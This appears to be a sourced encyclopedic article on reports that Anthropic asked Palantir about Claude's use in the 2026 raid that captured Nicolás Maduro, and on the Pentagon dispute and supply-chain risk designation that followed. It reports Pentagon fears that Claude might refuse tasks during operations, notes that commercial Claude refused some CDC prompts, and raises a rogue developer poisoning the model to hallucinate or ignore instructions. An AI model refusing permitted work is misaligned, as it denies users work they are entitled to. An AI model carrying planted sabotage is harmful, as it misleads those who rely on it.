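# Anthropic's question about Claude's use in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro

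## Background: the raid, Palantir's role and the contract dispute

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Palantir, a data-software contractor, had built Anthropic's AI model, Claude, into products for the US military. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reported that an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive soon afterwards. According to the article, the executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved, and reported the conversation to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Anthropic called this account false and said it had expressed no concerns to industry partners.

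The inquiry mattered because the Pentagon had come to rely on Claude for classified work and had no ready substitute. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later said on a podcast that the inquiry made him fear the software might refuse a task or fail in the next such operation. The Pentagon's leaders then realized that "we're potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative", as quoted in Fortune (2026). On 2 March 2026 Michael cited Anthropic's questioning in a four-page memorandum (the Michael memo) that gave the Pentagon's reasons for a supply-chain risk designation. Such a designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it bars the supplier from procurement for those systems. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held the designation unlawful in its *Order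 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A month later a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### The raid

The raid, codenamed Operation Absolute Resolve, came after four months of US strikes on boats that President Donald Trump said were carrying drugs. Reporting on the day of the raid, Fortune (2026) counted 35 known strikes and at least 115 deaths, and described a CIA drone strike on a docking area in late December as the first known direct operation on Venezuelan soil. At about 2 a.m. on 3 January, US forces began bombing military targets. Special forces then flew in by helicopter and seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, from a compound in Caracas. The US military took them to the warship USS Iwo Jima and then to New York, where they pleaded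 not guilty to drug-trafficking charges. The Trump administration defended the raid as law enforcement with military support, while many Democrats condemned it as lawless.

Venezuela's defence minister put the death toll at 83 in mid-January, according to AFP's *US strike against Maduro killed 47 Venezuelan soldiers* (2026). That total included 47 Venezuelan soldiers and 32 Cubans, which leaves four other people. It replaced the interior ministry's earlier figure of 100. AFP also reported more than 112 injured. Cuba's government also counted 32 Cuban dead, all military and police officers, according to OPB's *At least 24 Venezuelan security officers killed in US operation* (2026), published three days after the raid. Nobody on the American side died. The Pentagon reported seven injured service members, and a US official told AP (2026) that they had gunshot and shrapnel wounds. Civilian deaths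 are the least certain part of the toll because Caracas had not published a full breakdown when it revised its total. Homestead and Kavanagh's study of the cost of the Venezuelan and Caribbean operations, for Brown University's Costs of War project, gives approximately 75 known deaths, at least two of them civilians.

### How Claude reached classified systems

Claude reached the military's classified networks inside Palantir's software, not through a sale by Anthropic to the units that carried out the raid. Anthropic and Palantir announced the arrangement with Amazon Web Services on 7 November 2024. Palantir put Claude into its AI Platform, which its customers use to build applications, and hosted it in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, one of the Pentagon's strictest grades of cloud security. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*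 says that grade covers material up to "secret" and that Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model to run inside classified systems. Albergotti also names Amazon's Top Secret Cloud as a channel.

The companies said in general terms that Claude would process large amounts of complex data, identify patterns and trends, speed up document review and help officials make decisions in time-sensitive situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities". This description does not exclude military operations, and help with time-sensitive decisions fits them fairly well.

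Palantir was the prime contractor, which held the contract with the Pentagon, and Anthropic was a subcontractor, which supplied part of the product. The Pentagon therefore dealt with Anthropic through Palantir on these systems, and Anthropic's usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with Claude, also applied through Palantir. For Pentagon work, platform partners such as Palantir agreed to a looser version of the policy than the public one. Palantir and Anthropic held regular check-ins, and Albergotti places the inquiry at one of them.

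From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, again through partners' platforms. Anthropic explained in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, that it had used feedback from the agencies to shape these models. They handle classified material better than the commercial Claude, are better at certain languages and at analyzing cybersecurity data, and are less likely to refuse requests that the commercial version would turn down, including requests about military operations and threat analysis. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The usage restrictions were in force throughout, and the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk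 before the dispute.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a separate two-year agreement, with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop prototypes of AI tools for defence. Anthropic was to identify promising uses and eventually design a prototype service. This was its first direct agreement with the office, which gave Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI similar agreements with the same ceiling. Press accounts of the dispute often describe "the $200 million contract" as what Anthropic stood to lose. The agreement was at risk, but $200 million was its maximum value, and Claude reached the raid through Palantir, according to the reports that trace its route.

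When the raid took place, Claude was the only model of its class on the Pentagon's classified networks. Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to supply their models with fewer safeguards than ordinary users get, but only for unclassified work. The alarm that Michael described dates from this period, before the Pentagon had an alternative. By early March, Pentagon officials were saying that they had cleared xAI's and OpenAI's models for classified systems. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Anthropic's technology at the Pentagon had "already been replaced", with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

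### Reports of Claude's part in the raid

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 13 February 2026, almost six weeks after the raid. Its article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026) also carried, cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter" who said the military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the operation to capture Maduro. The Journal did not describe what Claude was used for, though it noted that AI tools in general can do anything from summarising documents to controlling autonomous drones. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Anthropic said it could not discuss whether Claude had been used in any specific operation.

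Reuters covered the story the same day but could not immediately verify it (Méndez and Babu, 2026, *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*). On 9 March, NPR still noted in *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) that it had no independent confirmation.

Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cited two sources of its own, both with knowledge of the situation, who said the military used Claude during the active operation as well as in the preparations. This is a stronger claim than the Journal's, which would loosely cover an analyst using Claude in December to sort satellite images of Caracas. Axios could not establish what Claude did. It noted that the military had earlier used the model to analyse satellite imagery and intelligence, which makes similar work in January plausible but doesn't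 show that it happened. Axios was also unsure whether the military had used Claude through Palantir, while the Journal's sources were definite that it had.

Albergotti gave the most concrete detail four days after the Journal's story, reporting that Claude appeared on the screens of officials who were monitoring the seizure of Maduro. Claude might have been summarising incoming reports or answering questions about a map, or it might have been an unused panel in a larger Palantir application. In a passage of the same article marked as his own view, Albergotti wrote that Claude "played no meaningful role" in the capture because the technology was not yet good enough. He drew on conversations with people at Palantir, who told him that language models usually make up about 10% to 20% of one of its custom applications, often to make the program easier to use and sometimes for particular data-mining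 tasks. Their account is informed evidence of how Palantir builds software in general, but weaker evidence of what happened in the January raid, and a component's share of an application is a poor measure of how much depended on it.

Some retellings, by contrast, went well beyond the reporting. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) said the Wall Street Journal had described "AI-enabled targeting" that helped with the bombing of sites in Caracas. The newspaper had reported the bombing and the use of Claude in consecutive paragraphs, without connecting them. The difference between analysis and targeting matters ethically, though experts doubt that the two can be clearly separated. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that if an AI gathers intelligence to identify targets and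 people then decide which to bomb, the human supervision his group wants is present, but those people still come to rely on the machine's choices. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University pointed to the many "boring applications" of language models, such as processing documents. Neither claimed to know whether Claude was used for analysis or targeting in the raid.

Official documents have since made it more credible that Claude was used in the raid. In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned "the use of their technology in our warfighting systems" at a time of active operations, and he referred to Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor". He did not name the raid in that passage, but an under secretary would be unlikely to defend a use that had never occurred, and the reference to a prime contractor supports the Journal's account of how Claude reached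 the military. After the appeals court ruled in September, Martinez (2026), in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*, relayed a White House correspondent's statement that the ruling confirmed Claude's involvement. Despite the "key role" in her headline, Martinez acknowledges that Claude's specific function remains undisclosed.

Some US personnel therefore likely had Claude running in their software during the raid, most probably through Palantir. The early reports from three outlets relied on anonymous sources who may overlap, so they cannot be counted as three independent confirmations, but the Pentagon's later conduct is consistent with them. No public source discloses what Claude did, and the evidence does not support confident claims that it chose targets or that it contributed nothing.

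### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in dispute when the raid took place. In autumn 2025 they began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and accept a clause that would let the department and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Later that year, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, the Pentagon extended the demand to every current and future deployment of Claude, including those on classified systems.

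Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defended the weapons ban on grounds of reliability, saying that it had neither trained nor tested Claude to wage lethal warfare without human oversight and that a mistake could be grave. It defended the surveillance ban mainly on the grounds that AI can collect and analyse information about people on a scale Congress did not foresee when it wrote the existing rules. A programme could therefore be lawful and still do what those rules were meant to prevent. An "all lawful uses" clause would not protect against that, so a promise to obey the law was not enough for Anthropic.

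Military officials told Albergotti that suppliers have no role in dictating how the Pentagon uses technology during operations. A senior official told Axios, in remarks that Scientific American repeated, that the two restrictions left a considerable grey area and that negotiating individual uses with a company was unworkable. The complaint has some merit, since "whole armies of lawyers" work on what illegal surveillance of Americans means, according to Probasco. Asaro allowed that surveillance may be impossible to define in the age of AI, but also suggested that officials may want the forbidden uses and call them a grey area to avoid admitting it. Albergotti compared Anthropic unfavourably with the maker of a fighter jet, who warns the air force at what G-force the plane becomes unreliable but seeks no guarantee that pilots will stay below it. The comparison suits the weapons restriction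 better than the surveillance one, because Anthropic's concern about surveillance was partly that Claude would be too effective at it.

Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began exchanging emails and draft contract language on these points on 4 December 2025, a month before the raid. The dispute therefore began before the raid and the inquiry, although Albergotti's sources traced the rupture in the relationship to the inquiry. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Three days later, in a speech about GenAI.mil, he said that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", which reporters took as aimed at Anthropic. The order and the speech came within ten days of the raid, but the demand was already months old, and the published accounts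 do not date the inquiry precisely enough to show whether Hegseth had heard of it when he spoke. The emails continued through January and February. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" or face designation as a supply-chain risk, and Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

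## What Anthropic asked, and whom

Most accounts of the inquiry agree that someone at Anthropic raised the raid with someone at Palantir. They differ on the Anthropic employee's rank, the setting, and whether the employee asked if the military had used Claude or how it had used Claude. None names either person or reports Palantir's reply. Anthropic disputes the story, but its denials do not rule out that a conversation took place.

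### The published accounts

The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story of Claude's use, gave the mildest version of the inquiry. Citing "people familiar with the matter", it reported that an Anthropic employee had asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had deployed Claude, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. A summary in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture*, has nearly the same wording. The Journal's sources could have worked for either company or for the government, so this version may not have come from the Pentagon.

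Axios got its version from the government. On 13 February it updated its first story to quote a senior official as saying, "Anthropic asked whether their software was used for the raid to capture Maduro". The official did not say whom Anthropic had asked. Two days later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* cited a senior administration official as saying that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive. Axios described its source in the same terms both times, and it may have been the same person.

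Albergotti reported on 17 February that an Anthropic official "discussed the operation" at a regular check-in with Palantir, but he did not report that the official asked a question. A senior Defense Department official told him that the Palantir executive had then reported the conversation to the Pentagon. On 21 February, Fortune (2026) relayed a report from The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that a top Anthropic official had contacted a senior Palantir executive to question how the military had used Claude.

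Michael told the story under his own name in two interviews on 5 March, both published the next day. In the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), he said that one of Anthropic's executives "called Palantir" after the raid and asked, "was our software used in that raid". He said he knew this because the question had alarmed Palantir enough that the company told him. According to the other interview, with the news site Pirate Wires (2026), a senior Palantir executive notified the Pentagon.

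In his memo of 2 March, Michael wrote only that Anthropic's "leadership" had questioned the use of its technology. He explained the remark under oath in paragraph 15 of his declaration of 17 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's summary, he was referring to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a vendor of operational support software for the Pentagon. The summary names neither Palantir nor the raid, but Palantir fits the description, and Michael had told the same story about Palantir and the raid twelve days before the declaration, so it is fairly safe to assume he meant them. Michael did not hear the conversation and, by his own account, learned of it from Palantir, so his oath is weaker evidence of what the executive said than testimony from someone who heard it.

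| Date (2026) | Account | Speaker | Recipient | Question or remark | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 February | Wall Street Journal, via SAN | Employee | "Counterpart" at Palantir | How the military deployed Claude | Not stated |
| 13 February | Senior official, to Axios | "Anthropic" | Not stated | Whether the raid involved Claude | Not stated |
| 15 February | Senior administration official, to Axios | Executive | Palantir executive | Whether the raid involved Claude | Anthropic executive "reached out" |
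| 17 February | Albergotti | Official | Senior Palantir executive | "Discussed the operation" | Regular check-in |
| 21 February | The Hill, via Fortune | Top official | Senior Palantir executive | How the military used Claude | Anthropic official "reached out" |
| 6 March | Michael, on All-In | "One of their execs" | Palantir | "Was our software used in that raid" | Executive "called" |
| 17 March | Michael's declaration, via the Northern District of California | Unnamed executive | Unnamed software vendor | Comment questioning "the propriety" of the use | Not stated |

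Much of this evidence repeats a single report. The Palantir executive described the conversation to the Pentagon, Michael relayed it to Hegseth, and officials then described it to reporters. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026) also says the Pentagon grew concerned after "hearing" that Anthropic had questions. The agreement among Axios' official, Albergotti's official and Michael shows that the government's account stayed fairly stable from February to March, but not that several people heard the question. If the Palantir executive misheard or exaggerated, all of their versions would repeat the mistake. Only the Journal and The Hill may have had sources outside this chain, and neither version, as retold, identifies its sources closely enough to tell.

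### "Whether" or "how"

An Anthropic representative who asked whether Claude was used in the raid probably did not know, while one who asked how the military had used it already knew or assumed that it had been used. Asking "how" is also easier to understand as a technical question, since suppliers ordinarily want to know what customers do with a product and how well it works. It is harder to see a technical reason to ask whether Claude was used in one particular raid, although an engineer tracing a fault might have one.

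The Journal, The Hill and Bloomberg Government report that Anthropic asked how Claude was used, while Axios' official and Michael, on All-In, say it asked whether Claude was used. On the podcast, Michael complained of an implication that any use of Claude in the raid might violate Anthropic's terms of service. The same day, he described to Pirate Wires a possible violation "if they didn't like the way it was used". The Pirate Wires article also says the executive wanted to know specifically how the military used Claude, but it takes that detail from the Journal, not from Michael. The difference in wording is too weak to show what Anthropic knew in January, because people seldom keep such wording straight when they recount a conversation they did not hear, and one short exchange could have contained both questions.

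Michael considered either question improper because, he said, Claude's use in the raid was itself classified. "So they were trying to get classified information," he told Pirate Wires. On this view, Palantir would have disclosed a secret just by answering yes. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, but a clearance does not entitle a company to every secret at that level. Michael's complaint could therefore be right even though both companies did classified work. Whether it is right depends on what the Anthropic representative wanted to know. People can discuss a widely reported raid without asking for anything secret. In Albergotti's version, the two simply discussed the operation, which does not establish that the Anthropic representative asked for classified details.

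### The speaker and the setting

Accounts give the speaker different titles, from "employee" to "leadership", but most are compatible. An executive is also an employee, and if the person at Palantir was a senior executive, the Journal's word "counterpart" suggests someone fairly senior at Anthropic too. The exception is "leadership", in Michael's memo, which his declaration narrowed to one executive. The Northern District of California used both "executive" and "employee" in the same order.

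Later accounts also made the person who asked more senior. On 24 February Pirate Wires (2026) described the Journal's story as being about "someone at Anthropic". By 6 March, the site's interview with Michael described it as being about "a senior Anthropic executive". Rank matters because a question from a company officer is better evidence of the company's intentions than one from the person who looks after the Palantir account. The evidence favours an executive, but it comes mainly from officials who heard the story from Palantir.

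"Reached out" and "called" suggest that someone at Anthropic contacted Palantir to ask about the raid. In Albergotti's version, the subject came up at a meeting that the companies, which shared a product, would have held anyway, at a time when the raid dominated the news. Both descriptions could be true if the meeting took place by telephone, or if the officials used "reached out" loosely. If they conflict, Albergotti's deserves somewhat more weight because it is more specific and appears in an article otherwise unflattering to Anthropic. However, a source friendly to the company would have had a reason to stress that the meeting was routine.

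Nobody has claimed that Anthropic put the question to the Pentagon itself. The official's first remark to Axios could be read that way, but the later version named Palantir, and so did Michael. When a host of All-In suggested that Anthropic had gone behind Michael's back, he replied, "I don't want to accuse them of that," and pointed out that Palantir was the prime contractor and Anthropic its subcontractor. A subcontractor would normally ask the prime contractor about how its product is used, so the choice of Palantir is not suspicious in itself.

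### Anthropic's denials

Anthropic responded to the official's claim in the updated Axios story of 13 February. A spokesperson said the company "has not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations" with the Pentagon or industry partners, "including Palantir", apart from "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

The part about the Pentagon contradicts no published account, since every version that names a recipient names Palantir or a vendor like it. If the part about partners is true, no Anthropic executive made a special call to ask about the raid, and no one at the company voiced moral or legal doubts to Palantir about Claude's role in it. The statement would still allow the two companies to have discussed the raid at a scheduled meeting, for instance how well Claude had performed. That exception fits the regular check-in that Albergotti described four days later, so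 his account and Anthropic's could both be right about the meeting and still disagree about what the Anthropic official said there, or about how the Palantir executive took it.

An employee may also have asked the question on their own initiative, in which case a spokesperson could honestly believe that Anthropic had discussed nothing with Palantir. Anthropic has not offered this explanation.

Another statement from the same day makes it less clear what "strictly technical" meant. Anthropic told the Journal that any use of Claude had to comply with its usage policies and that "we work closely with our partners to ensure compliance", as quoted in Pirate Wires. Checking whether a customer complied is not ordinarily a technical matter, and a supplier that checks through its partners will eventually have to ask them what the customer did. Anthropic did not say whether it counted such conversations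 as technical. If it did count them, the exception is wide enough to cover a question about whether or how the military had used Claude in the raid.

Anthropic's denial changed over the following two weeks. The version that Axios published on 15 February no longer named Palantir, but still covered it as an industry partner. Anthropic also added that its talks with the Pentagon had dealt with its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, "none of which relate to current operations". This separated the inquiry about the raid from concerns that Anthropic had certainly raised with the Pentagon. In January, a Reuters article quoted by Pirate Wires had reported that Anthropic's representatives were worried about spying on Americans and about weapons targeting without enough human oversight. Those worries concerned the terms of a future contract, so the phrase "raised concerns" in accounts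 of the dispute may refer to them rather than to the raid.

On 17 February a spokesman told Albergotti that the account of the exchange with Palantir was "false", and that Anthropic had not "expressed concerns to" any partners. He again made an exception for routine technical discussions. Read literally, the denial did not rule out concerns raised in those discussions, though he probably did not intend that. He also did not say whether it was false that the conversation took place, that the Anthropic official disapproved, or both.

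On 24 February, Hegseth brought up the inquiry at his meeting with Amodei, in front of several senior officials, including Michael, who by his own account had received Palantir's report. Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised any such concerns with Palantir, or had even broached the topic beyond "standard operating conversations", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The last phrase is Axios' paraphrase. It is broader than "strictly technical matters", since a standard conversation between a subcontractor and its prime contractor could cover contracts and customers as well as engineering.

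Two days later, in the public statement refusing the Pentagon's terms, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations", as quoted by the federal court for the Northern District of California. The sentence makes no exception for routine talks. It also covers only objections, and asking whether or how the military used a product does not necessarily mean objecting to that use.

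Some reporters treated these denials as an acknowledgment that the inquiry had happened. Ma (2026) wrote in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Anthropic "has characterized the inquiry as routine". Scientific American wrote that Anthropic disputed that the outreach was meant to signal disapproval of a specific operation. Their inference is reasonable, because Anthropic would have had little need for an exception if it was sure nobody had mentioned the raid. But the spokesperson may have added the exception as a precaution, because they could not vouch for every conversation between two companies that worked together daily. Anthropic's quoted statements neither confirm nor deny that anyone asked Palantir about the raid.

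### Palantir's public statements

Palantir was the other party to the conversation, so it could confirm or correct the Pentagon's account. It did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the first report (Méndez and Babu). Its chief executive, Alex Karp, spoke about the wider dispute at a summit in early March, where he defended Palantir's record on surveillance and said, "I end up in every conversation that I don't want to be in" (Fortune, 2026).

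Karp came closer to the subject on 12 March, in an interview with Mathews at Palantir's conference for users of its AI platform. "We are legitimately still in the middle of all this," he said (Mathews, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products…*). He said he had been in numerous discussions with everyone involved, but would not describe them because he did not want to "out conversations" or "bash people". He neither confirmed nor denied that Anthropic had asked about the raid.

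The interview came a week after Michael had publicly identified Palantir as his source. Karp did not use it to correct him, which mildly supports the claim that Palantir made a report. The support is only mild because Karp had commercial reasons not to contradict either the Pentagon, a major customer, or Anthropic, whose model his products still used. He also sympathized with the Pentagon's side of the argument, telling Mathews that it should have "wide license" to use such products. His silence does not support any particular wording of the question. The descriptions of what the Palantir executive heard, and of the alarm it caused, come from government officials and unnamed sources, not from a public statement by Palantir.

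### The date

None of the accounts dates the inquiry, but it came after the raid on 3 January and before 13 February, when the official told Axios that it had "caused real concerns across the Department of War". Anthropic therefore cannot have been reacting to press reports of Claude's use, which first appeared that day.

Michael's memo probably lists his complaints in order of gravity rather than date. It puts Anthropic's questioning last, after the company's conduct in "the final weeks of negotiations", and places it "during a time of active military operations". Read as a timeline, this would put the questioning at the end of this period, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Michael himself told All-In that the executive called after the raid, which had lasted only hours, so by "active military operations" he probably meant something broader than the raid.

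Albergotti dated the conversation more closely, putting it "soon after" the raid and tracing the roots of the conflict to early January. The most likely date is therefore in the first half of January, within about ten days of the raid. An email that Amodei sent to the Pentagon on 15 January might be another clue. According to the Northern District of California, he assured officials in it that Anthropic's proposals did not amount to "second-guessing" their expertise in conducting operations. He might have written this because Michael had just complained to him about the inquiry, but the email was about contract terms, and the assurance makes sense without such a complaint.

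## How the Pentagon took the question

Pentagon officials took the inquiry as a warning that they might lose access to Claude in the middle of an operation. According to Albergotti's source in the department, the Palantir executive who reported the conversation was alarmed because it implied that Anthropic might resist the military's use of its technology. Michael also worried, in remarks on the All-In podcast quoted by Ma, that "some guardrail" might cause a refusal in "the next fight like this one". He raised this with Hegseth and described the result as a "whoa moment" for the department's whole leadership.

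### The reasoning

No official has set out the reasoning in full, but their statements fit together as an argument:

1. After the raid, someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's part in it.
2. The question implied that Anthropic disapproved.
3. A supplier that disapproves of an operation might withhold its software during the next one, or let the software refuse a task.
4. The military relied on Claude for classified work and had no substitute.
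5. The military's reliance on Claude was therefore unsafe.

The accounts of what Anthropic asked differ in wording, but the differences don't affect the argument, which depends much more on inferring disapproval from a question. A senior administration official told Axios in mid-February that Anthropic had raised the matter "in such a way to imply that they might disapprove", because there had been "kinetic fire" during the raid and people had been shot. The official hedged twice, with "imply" and "might", and is not known to have heard the conversation. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to the use, so officials who still held this reading in late February had to disbelieve him.

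Officials had several dangers in mind when they spoke of losing Claude. One was that the model might refuse a task because of how Anthropic had trained it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Anthropic had built Claude Gov to refuse less often. Such a refusal would also have little to do with an Anthropic executive's opinion of the Maduro raid, since the model's behaviour comes from its training and the executive formed that opinion afterwards.

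Another danger was contractual. Albergotti wrote that military planners feared relying on a company like Palantir and then learning during an operation that some requirement barred them from continuing to use its product. He recalled that Elon Musk had reportedly cut off Starlink, his satellite internet service, during a Ukrainian operation because he feared escalation. That example makes the planners' worry understandable. Amodei, however, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier. A company that planned to withdraw its product during an operation would be unlikely to make that offer, although an offer made in negotiations isn't binding.

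Michael's third fear was sabotage. On the podcast he raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to hallucinate on purpose or ignore instructions. One angry employee could do this, whatever the company's leaders thought. A source familiar with the matter had told Axios that some Anthropic engineers were uneasy about working with the Pentagon, though unease is far short of sabotage. The Northern District of California later found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once it was deployed, but that finding does not cover tampering before delivery.

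Officials acknowledged that the military relied on Claude. The official who spoke to Axios threatened to drop Anthropic but conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications. Michael said that Claude had become "deeply embedded" in the department, partly because Anthropic's rivals had been slower to pursue large organisations and to send engineers to work alongside them.

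Anthropic's question about the raid may have made the Pentagon's leaders notice their reliance on a single model, but that reliance was unsafe whether or not Anthropic had asked. In September, Michael told reporters that depending on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". If that model had been Google's Gemini, he said, and Gemini had fallen behind its competitors, the troops would have been left with an inferior tool (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

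The Pentagon could reduce its reliance on one supplier by adding others, and Michael tried to do so. He contacted OpenAI, brought in xAI and tried to get Google's models approved for classified work. "I want all of them," he said on the podcast, on the same terms, because "I need redundancy". But keeping Claude alongside the other three models would give the Pentagon more redundancy than removing it. To justify removing Claude altogether, officials also needed to show that Anthropic would be dangerous even as one supplier among several. Neither the inquiry nor the military's reliance shows this, and Michael argued for it in his memo mainly on other grounds.

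### Hegseth's January memorandum and speech

On 9 January, Hegseth issued the department's new AI strategy, which put the "any lawful use" rule in a subsection headed, in part, "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Three days later, he gave a speech about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". If Michael had already told him about Anthropic's inquiry, both the strategy and the speech could look like responses to it.

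The memorandum was very probably not a response to Anthropic's question. For the question to have prompted it, an Anthropic official would have had to speak to Palantir, Palantir to the Pentagon, and Michael to Hegseth, all within six days of the raid. Hegseth's staff would then have had to add a rule covering all suppliers to a department-wide strategy. The Pentagon had already made the same demand of Anthropic in the autumn. The phrase about utopian idealism could well have been aimed at Anthropic, but it would have applied to the company equally well before the raid.

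The speech is harder to rule out. Hegseth had three more days to hear about the inquiry, and a speaker can add a sentence at short notice. His remark also seems a little strong for the occasion, since he was announcing GenAI.mil, which gave Pentagon staff AI models for unclassified work. Albergotti described the speech right after reporting that the exchange with Palantir had led to a rupture, so a reader might easily connect the two.

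But he did not report that Hegseth knew of the exchange on 12 January, and he dated the exchange only to "soon after" the raid. Michael, as Ma quotes him, did not say when he went to Hegseth. The remark also has an obvious meaning unrelated to the raid, because Anthropic bans fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Northern District of California took it as a reference to the Pentagon's discussions with the company. No good evidence links the speech to the inquiry, though learning when Michael went to Hegseth could change that.

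### The threats of February

The Pentagon's threats became public on 15 February, two days after the first press reports of Claude's use in the raid, when Axios reported that the department was considering cutting its ties with Anthropic. The senior administration official said "everything's on the table", including reducing or ending the partnership, though the military would first need an "orderly replacement". The official complained mainly about the two restrictions and the chance that Claude might unexpectedly block some uses. The official also described a wider culture clash with Anthropic, calling it the most "ideological" of the AI laboratories. According to Axios, these tensions had recently come to a head over the raid.

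Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, confirmed in a statement to both Albergotti and Fortune that the relationship with Anthropic "is being reviewed", and said that the country's partners must "be willing to help our warfighters win in any fight". He mentioned neither the raid nor the inquiry. His wording could apply to a supplier that had qualms about the Maduro raid or to one that refused to let its model run autonomous weapons.

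Unnamed officials were blunter. One told Albergotti that the military was losing trust in Anthropic and had begun to see its models as a possible "supply chain risk", and vaguely threatened to bar subcontractors from using them. Another told Axios that Hegseth was "close" to a decision that would force companies doing business with the military to cut ties with Anthropic too. *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) reported that this official expected the separation to be very painful and promised to "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this". Gioino noted that the government usually reserves the "supply chain risk" designation for foreign adversaries, and said the closest precedent was its 2019 ban on the Chinese company Huawei.

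The promise to punish Anthropic goes beyond the worry that Michael described. An official who feared losing Claude during an operation would want a replacement and a smooth handover. Punishing the company would not make the next operation safer, unless the purpose was to deter other suppliers from setting their own conditions.

### The ultimatum and the orders of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also attended, and the government did not dispute her account of the meeting in court. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe, insecure or open to tampering.

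Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other federal agency. He warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

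These two threats are hard to explain as responses to a single danger. Compelling Anthropic to keep supplying Claude made sense if Hegseth feared that the company would withdraw it during an operation, but would have been reckless if he feared that the company would sabotage it. The threats are easier to understand as two ways to pressure a company that would not sign. Axios reported that Hegseth brought up the inquiry at the meeting, but his condition for lifting the threats concerned only the contract.

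Amodei refused in public on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In his Truth Social post, he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

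Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned Venezuela, Maduro or Palantir. Trump wrote that Anthropic had tried to make the Pentagon obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution". Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The veto accusation is the closest to Anthropic's question about the raid, since an official might suspect that a company that asks about an operation afterwards will next want a say beforehand. But Hegseth had used the word "veto" about Anthropic's restrictions three days earlier, so the raid isn't needed to explain why he used it again.

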